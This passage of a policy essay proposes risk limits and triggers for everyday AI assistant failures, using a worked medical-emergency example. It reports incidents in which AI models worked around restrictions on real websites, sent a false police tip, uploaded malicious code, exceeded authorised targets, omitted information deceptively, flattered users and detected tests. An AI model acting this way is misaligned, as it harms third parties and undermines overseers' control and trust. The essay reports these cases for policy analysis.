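OpenAI had a reasonable case for releasing the models, which behaved no worse than GPT-6 Astra on most tests. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the new Astra also did better on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. The French railway rule allows such trade-offs, but as with Waymo and the school buses, the known fault still needed attention. OpenAI reduced the fault in Codex. However, it also sold the models through its developer interface from the first day, and a business building its own agent there would presumably have to write similar instructions itself.

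The claim that the models were no worse overall is also less certain than it looks. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested. Mowshowitz argues that tests become more misleading as models improve, so equal scores may mean that safety is getting worse. This is a good reason to check real use after the release, though it doesn't prove that the model behaves worse outside tests.

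OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists the omissions under the heading "Blocker Deception". In 2025, OpenAI had promised to treat deception, among other problems, as a possible reason to block a release. Releasing the models didn't necessarily break that promise, because it only required OpenAI to consider the problem. The promise is vague enough that it is hard to break, and it gives users little protection.

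### Anthropic suspends its own tests

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. During tests and internal work, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases Claude had run into a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

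In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026; The Business Times, *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites*, 2026). The police marked the tip as spam, so it did no damage, but they called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report it "unacceptable".

Anthropic was right not to judge the incident by its minimal impact alone. A detective might have believed the tip and questioned an innocent person, who had never agreed to take part in a test of an AI model. The incident was harmless because of what the police did, and Anthropic couldn't count on them to do the same next time.

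Earlier incidents had been more serious. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes tests in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. One model uploaded malicious code to a public software library, and another attacked a real company's website in four runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes the company's response, a detector that blocks a model's attempts to break out of a test, ends the task and alerts a person.

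The suspension in October is stronger evidence of caution than a software correction would be, because Anthropic gave up some realism in its own tests. But it is weak evidence of how the company would treat a fault in a product. Customers could keep using Claude online, so the suspension inconvenienced Anthropic but probably reduced its revenue very little.

### Should companies make these decisions alone?

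Companies are well placed to find and correct failures because they have the records of users' conversations and can act quickly. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o within about five days of starting to roll out the new version, whereas the American road safety regulator opened its first investigation of Waymo over school buses about two months after the company released the faulty software.

A company can also use an incident to design a test. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it was authorised to work on. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI cautions in the model's system card that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

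OpenAI also deserves credit for publishing embarrassing results. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, called it a positive sign that the company had detected and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour. If regulators punished companies for every bad result they disclosed, companies would have a reason to stop looking for failures.

But speed helps only after a company has noticed the problem, and Anthropic took two months to report the false tip. Companies also earn more when more people use their assistants, which tempts them to trust a trial in which users liked the product.

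A company can also reassure itself by choosing, after it sees the results, whether to emphasise the trend or the absolute level of failures, since one of them will usually look acceptable. When ChatGPT's replies to people in distress improved, OpenAI published the relative improvement in ordinary use but not the failure rate. When GPT-5.6 Sol behaved worse than earlier models, OpenAI emphasised that the absolute number was low. Both statements were accurate, and OpenAI didn't hide the increase.

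Competition also puts pressure on these decisions. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements for severe risks if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that this doesn't increase the overall risk. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition.

Other industries deal with this partly through safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI calls them an aspiration in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Its first guidelines cover training its most advanced models. A safety case for answering questions about medicines would be more modest, and it would require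 a company to define "safe enough" before seeing the results.

The evidence supports letting companies largely handle finding and fixing everyday failures, but not letting them decide in private, and after the fact, how many failures are acceptable. They could set limits in advance without waiting for a law. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a system card from early October, already includes a Blocker Deception test. OpenAI could have announced then how large an increase in omissions would delay its next model, and everyone could have checked six weeks later whether GPT-6.2 passed.

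## What limits and triggers could be set for AI assistants?

A workable limit on an everyday failure would start with how much harm people will tolerate and convert that into a failure rate a company can measure. Triggers would also be needed, because an assistant can stay under its limit while one particular fault keeps hurting people. A trigger is a type of finding, specified in advance, that requires a company or regulator to act. Most existing proposals are about catastrophes or industrial equipment, but parts of them also apply to everyday failures of AI assistants.

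### What existing proposals offer

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares the capability thresholds that most AI companies use with risk thresholds, which state how likely a given amount of harm is allowed to be. It argues that risk thresholds are better in principle, because they concern the harm itself, but that nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably enough to depend on the estimates. It therefore recommends that companies first choose a risk threshold, then work out which capabilities would push the risk above it, and base most decisions on those capabilities, which are easier to test.

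They had cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control in mind, though they note that the same tools can probably be applied to many other harms. For everyday failures, companies can base the threshold on the failure rate instead of capabilities. The main reason they give for choosing a threshold early also applies here, because it makes it harder for companies to decide afterwards that whatever risk they found is acceptable, which companies have strong incentives to do.

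Behrens and Özcan also wrote mainly about catastrophic risk. In the industries they studied, exceeding a limit has a definite consequence. Britain's nuclear regulator, for example, can revoke a plant's licence, and the plant must then stay shut until the operator finds ways to reduce the risk and the regulator approves a new safety case. The AI company policies they reviewed in October 2024 were vaguer about both conditions and consequences, and dealt only with whether to release a model. Medicines regulators keep collecting data after a drug goes on sale, and in Denmark the balance of benefit and risk can change as the data come in. This continued monitoring is probably the most useful precedent for assistants, because many of their failures appear only in ordinary use.

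*AI risk thresholds*, which the International Center for Future Generations wrote for the 2025 AI summit in Paris, calls for international standards. International limits make sense for disasters that cross borders, but they are less necessary for advice about chest pain. A national regulator may be better placed to set limits for such advice, since good advice depends partly on how quickly an ambulance will come.

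*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of checking X-ray images of welds: a human inspector, an image-recognition model, and a hybrid in which the inspector looks only at images the model flags as having a serious defect. The comparison assumes that the inspector costs £350 per image and never makes a mistake. Three of the paper's five authors list HSE as an affiliation.

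For a sound weld, the hybrid had an expected cost of about £44, far less than the inspector. For a defective one, its expected cost was £1,400 to £2,100 higher than the inspector's, mainly because the model sometimes missed a defect that could later cause a leak or a rupture. If the three kinds of defect were equally common, the hybrid was better only when more than about 84.5% of the welds were sound, so the same model could be a good choice at one site but not at another. Similarly, an assistant might do more good than harm among healthy people who worry about every twinge, but not among people with heart disease.

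Di Francesco and colleagues also calculated the value of testing the model further. Testing it on 100 more images of one type of defect was worth at most £5,107. More testing on sound welds was worth nothing, because no result was likely to change which method was best. An AI company could use the same principle to decide which failure rates to measure more precisely. But the calculation depended on 246 test images with known answers and a price for every mistake, and most everyday AI failures have neither.

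### What a limit has to specify

A regulator would have to make at least six choices. The right-hand column shows one possible set for an assistant that people consult in medical emergencies, using HSE's limits for the public.

| Choice | Possible answer for medical emergencies |
|---|---|
| Kind of harm | Death after the assistant wrongly advises someone to wait |
| Unit of exposure | One person's emergencies in a year |
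| Group protected | People who consult the assistant in an emergency, with separate figures for children |
| Upper limit, above which the company must reduce the risk or stop | A 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year |
| Lower limit, below which the regulator normally asks for nothing more | A one in a million chance of death per year |
| Duty in between | Keep adding safeguards until the next one would cost far more than it gains |

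The first three choices affect how strict the numbers should be. Koessler and colleagues point out that a limit on a narrow category of harm should be stricter than a limit on a broad one, because the narrow category is only part of the total. American rocket launches used to have separate limits for debris, toxic gas and blast, each set at 30 in a million. The regulator replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million, roughly their sum.

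A limit on added risk should also be an absolute number. A 5% increase in deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than a 5% increase in deaths from shark attacks.

The upper and lower limits used in other industries give only rough guidance. Many regulators use one in a million per year for the risk to an individual. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, however, the acceptable yearly probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Some rules are stricter for certain groups. American oil and gas facilities, for example, must meet tighter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons, where people can't easily get away. This is a reasonable precedent for stricter limits on assistants that talk to children.

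### A worked example

Suppose that an assistant has one billion users, and that two million of them consult it in a medical emergency each year, once each. It wrongly tells 1% of these people to wait, and 2% of those die who would otherwise have lived. (These numbers are invented.) The number of deaths is:

2,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 400 a year

Averaged over all users, the risk is 4 in 10 million per year, below HSE's broadly acceptable level of 1 in a million. For the people who had an emergency, it is 1 in 5,000, twice HSE's upper limit for the public.

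The risk per emergency is the better measure of the assistant, because it wouldn't fall if more healthy people signed up. On a fair reading of HSE's method, though, the company could object that the limit is for people who live near a plant, not for people already caught in an accident. Nobody knows in January who will have an emergency that year. A user with a heart condition might have a 1 in 20 chance of consulting the assistant in an emergency, which would make their yearly risk 1 in 100,000, within the tolerable region.

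Nobody can count the 400 deaths directly, so the regulator would need to convert the limit on deaths into a limit on wrong advice:

- Upper limit: 0.0001 ÷ 0.02 = 0.5% of emergencies
- Lower limit: 0.000001 ÷ 0.02 = 0.005% of emergencies, or 1 in 20,000

A company could check both. By the rule of three, the company would need 60,000 emergency conversations without a failure to show that the rate was below 1 in 20,000. This assistant handles that many emergency conversations in about 11 days. Recognising the emergencies and judging the replies would be harder than finding enough conversations. The 2% would also have to come from medical research, and if the true figure were 4%, both limits on wrong advice would need to be twice as strict.

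The assistant also prevents some deaths. Suppose it persuades 50,000 people to get help who would otherwise have stayed at home, and 2% of them would have died. It then saves 1,000 people, while its wrong advice causes 400 deaths, so 600 fewer people die than without it. If it persuaded only 10,000 people, it would save 200, and 200 more people would die than without it. The assistant breaks even at 20,000 people, the number it wrongly tells to wait, because the death rate is the same in both groups.

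A company can't assume that its assistant meets that limit, because the 2024 models in the Oxford trial didn't help people decide what to do.

HSE's upper limit doesn't allow for deaths prevented, so it would rule out the assistant even if it saved 600 more people than it killed. That strictness suits a chemical plant, whose neighbours may get little from it, better than an emergency adviser, which helps the same people it puts at risk. Medicines are a better model, since regulators approve drugs with dangerous side effects if patients gain more than they lose. It would make sense to apply the upper limit to net deaths, while the duty to keep reducing risk would still cover all 400 deaths the assistant causes.

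### What would a safeguard cost?

The company is considering two safeguards, either of which would prevent half of the 400 deaths. One is a blunt warning. Whenever a user mentions a symptom on a long list, the assistant tells them to go to hospital and refuses to discuss it further. With the other, the assistant asks a few questions about the symptoms before giving any advice.

UKOPA puts the current British value of preventing a death at about £2.5 million. It took HSE's figure of £1 million from 2001, raised it in line with retail prices, and advises companies to treat the result as a minimum. To test a safeguard, it first calculates the cost of each death prevented:

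cost per death prevented = yearly cost ÷ (yearly deaths before − yearly deaths after)

Dividing this by £2.5 million gives the ratio to compare with the disproportion factor. All the other figures in this table are invented:

| | Blunt warning | Questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from wrong advice prevented | 200 | 200 |
| Deaths caused by the safeguard | 40 | 10 |
| Net deaths prevented | 160 | 190 |
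| Needless emergency visits, at £400 each | 3 million (£1,200 million) | 300,000 (£120 million) |
| People refused useful help, at £10 each | 20 million (£200 million) | 1 million (£10 million) |
| Building and running the safeguard | £20 million | £20 million |
| **Total yearly cost** | **£1,420 million** | **£150 million** |
| Cost per death prevented | £8.9 million | £0.8 million |
| Ratio to £2.5 million | 3.6 | 0.3 |

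The safeguards also cause some deaths. Needless visits delay treatment for other patients, and some people who get no useful answer give up and stay at home. These deaths should be subtracted from the lives saved rather than counted among the financial costs.

Asking questions first passes every version of the test because it costs less than its benefit is worth. The result for the blunt warning depends on the disproportion factor. With a factor of 2, which HSE's nuclear inspectors used for low risks to the public, the company could reject the warning. With a factor of 10, which they used for high risks and which UKOPA recommends to its members, the company would have to adopt it if there were no better option.

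A factor of 10 would be hard to defend here, because the company would pay only £20 million, while hospitals and users would bear the other £1,400 million. Hospitals can't use money spent on needless visits to treat other patients. It would be better to apply a high factor to the company's own costs and a factor close to 1 to costs that fall on the public. The company then couldn't refuse to spend the £20 million, but it also couldn't protect itself from criticism by sending people to emergency departments needlessly.

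The result also depends on the failure rate. If the assistant wrongly told only 0.1% of people to wait, there would be 40 deaths, and each safeguard would prevent 20 of them. The blunt warning would still cause 40 deaths, twice as many as it prevented. Asking questions first would prevent a net ten deaths at a ratio of 6, so it would be required if the factor were 10, but not if it were 2. As assistants improve, a safeguard that was once essential can become harmful, so companies need to retest old safeguards as well as new models.

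A calculation like this should inform the decision but not settle it. HM Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, takes a similar view of its own spending. Its *Green Book Review 2025 one year on* rejects arbitrary cutoffs for the ratio of benefits to costs, and says that a project whose benefits are worth less than its costs isn't automatically poor value.

### When should a company act whatever the average?

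Limits apply to averages, which can hide a problem that needs attention. At least four findings should each require a company to act, even if its assistant is well under the limit.

**A rising rate.** A rising failure rate suggests that something has gone wrong, and under the scheme by Mengesha and colleagues the problem then counts as "escalating" unless exposure is falling. But the trigger has to allow for chance. Suppose a company normally finds 100 failures of some kind in its monthly sample. Even if nothing changes, the count will exceed 120 about one month in 44 and 130 about one month in 600. If the company tracked 20 such kinds of failure, it would make 240 checks a year, so a trigger at 120 would give five or six false alarms a year, and one at 130 about one every two and a half years. The company should also compare the rate with a fixed baseline, because a gradual rise could otherwise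 go unnoticed.

**Higher failure rates in vulnerable groups.** A company could commit to act if the failure rate for children, or for people who seem to be in crisis, was more than twice the average. It would have to estimate users' ages or states of mind from their private conversations. Checking a small random sample of conversations would intrude less than labelling every user.

**Irreversible harm.** Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger margin of safety for harm that is more serious and harder to undo. A simple trigger would be a single death, or a permanent loss of important data, in which the assistant probably played a part. This trigger could be too sensitive for a very large assistant. The assistant in the example causes more than one death a day, so the trigger would always be on. It would work better if it applied only to deaths that revealed a new fault. That requires a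 record of known faults, such as the "hazard logs" that safety engineers use to track each hazard and who has to deal with it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) suggests that AI developers are already well placed to keep these logs.

Once a company can **reproduce a fault and correct it at little cost**, the failure rate hardly matters, as in Waymo's school bus recall. An AI company could have a fixed number of days to make the correction or publish its reasons for waiting. The deadline should leave time for testing, since a hasty change can introduce a new fault.

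### Matching the response to the trigger

A trigger is of little use if the company decides what to do only after it goes off. Koessler and colleagues suggest several responses short of a ban. A company that crosses a threshold might have to tell its board or its regulator, either of which could have the power to veto a release, or carry out a further set of tests with outside experts. For everyday failures, the responses could look like this:

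| Finding | First response | If that doesn't solve it |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is below the lower limit and steady | Keep monitoring | Not needed |
| The rate is rising | Have people check a sample and look for the cause | Go back to the previous version |
| Failures are concentrated in a vulnerable group | Tell the regulator and add protection for that group | Stop offering the feature to that group |
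| Irreversible harm reveals a new fault | Keep the records, search for similar cases and add a temporary safeguard | Suspend the feature |
| There is a known and cheap fix | Make the correction by the deadline | The regulator orders the correction |
| Net harm is above the upper limit | Tell the board and the regulator, and restrict the feature at once | Withdraw the feature until new evidence supports its return |

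Restoring an earlier version is often the best response to a sudden fault, an option nuclear plants don't have. OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o within days when an update made it flatter its users. This works less well when earlier versions share the fault or when the new version also fixed something dangerous.

Withdrawal should usually apply to one feature rather than the whole assistant. If the assistant in the example saves 600 more people a year than it kills, about 50 more people would die each month without its emergency advice. But if an agent keeps deleting the wrong files, the company can remove its ability to delete files and leave everything else working.

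### Won't companies game the numbers?

Koessler and colleagues accept that thresholds give companies a reason to produce low risk estimates, and that uncertain estimates are easy to skew. A company could count advice to "see a doctor soon" as a correct reply to someone having a heart attack, or classify fewer conversations as emergencies to keep awkward cases out of the count.

They suggest bringing in outside assessors and having different people estimate each step, so that nobody could easily steer the final number. In the example, one team could estimate how many conversations were emergencies, a second how many replies were wrong, and a third how many people died as a result. The regulator could also define in advance what counts as a wrong reply, choose the sample, and count harmful refusals as failures.

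Without a limit, a company can skew its risk estimates and also decide afterwards what level of risk is acceptable. Setting a limit beforehand prevents it from moving the standard, but makes skewing the estimates more tempting. This is an improvement on balance, because an auditor can check a count of failures against the original conversations but can't check a private judgement that the risk was low enough.

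### What about harms that nobody can count?

Death is the easiest harm to define, but it is much harder to say how many people have become a little more isolated, or more certain of something false, because an assistant kept agreeing with them. Feakins and colleagues note that some research on AI safety cases defines harm as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, which leaves out the psychological effects of sycophancy. They ask who gets to decide which harms count. Koessler and colleagues think regulators could start with harms that are fairly easy to measure, as long as they also consider the other harms and work on ways to measure them.

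Companies might well reduce the harms they measure and ignore the rest. But measures already exist for some harms that once seemed impossible to count, such as the share of Claude's conversations that could seriously distort someone's beliefs. Several of the triggers also don't need a rate. A company that knows its assistant encourages a delusion, and knows how to stop it, can act without estimating how many people have that delusion.

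If even this isn't possible, the company can at least write down which risks it has accepted and why. Feakins and colleagues give the example of a developer that trains its model on people's ratings to reduce harmful answers, and accepts some extra sycophancy as a result. That may be a sensible trade-off, but outsiders can challenge it only if they know about it. The company also has to update the record as the assistant changes. Engineers use the term "paper safety" for documents that merely confirm what a company had already decided.

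### Who should choose?

The arithmetic can show the downsides of a limit, but not how many deaths or needless hospital visits people should accept. According to an OECD.AI article also called *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, participants in discussions at the Paris summit agreed that thresholds involve many value judgements and that expressing them as probabilities can hide this. They wanted governments, developers, civil society, academics and the public to help set thresholds.

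Koessler and colleagues think regulators should ideally set the thresholds, because regulators have more legitimacy than companies and better incentives when other people bear the harm. Experts in a survey described in Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* similarly said that thresholds may work only if legitimate third parties choose them. The survey was about severe risks, but the argument applies at least as well to everyday ones, which affect far more people.

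However, regulators know much less than companies about how assistants fail, and could take years to agree on a limit. Behrens and Özcan note that the United States introduced safety guidelines for federal dams only after several had failed in the 1970s. In the meantime, a company could publish provisional limits, with a date by which the regulator would confirm or replace them. The regulator would set the limit and decide how to count failures, and the company would choose how to meet the limit, so the rules wouldn't require a safeguard that might soon be out of date.

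Public consultation can easily become a formality, as the FDA's did when it chose one in a million. People might have more to say if they were asked a concrete question, such as whether they would accept three million needless trips to hospital to prevent 160 deaths, rather than whether 1 in 10,000 is an acceptable yearly risk.
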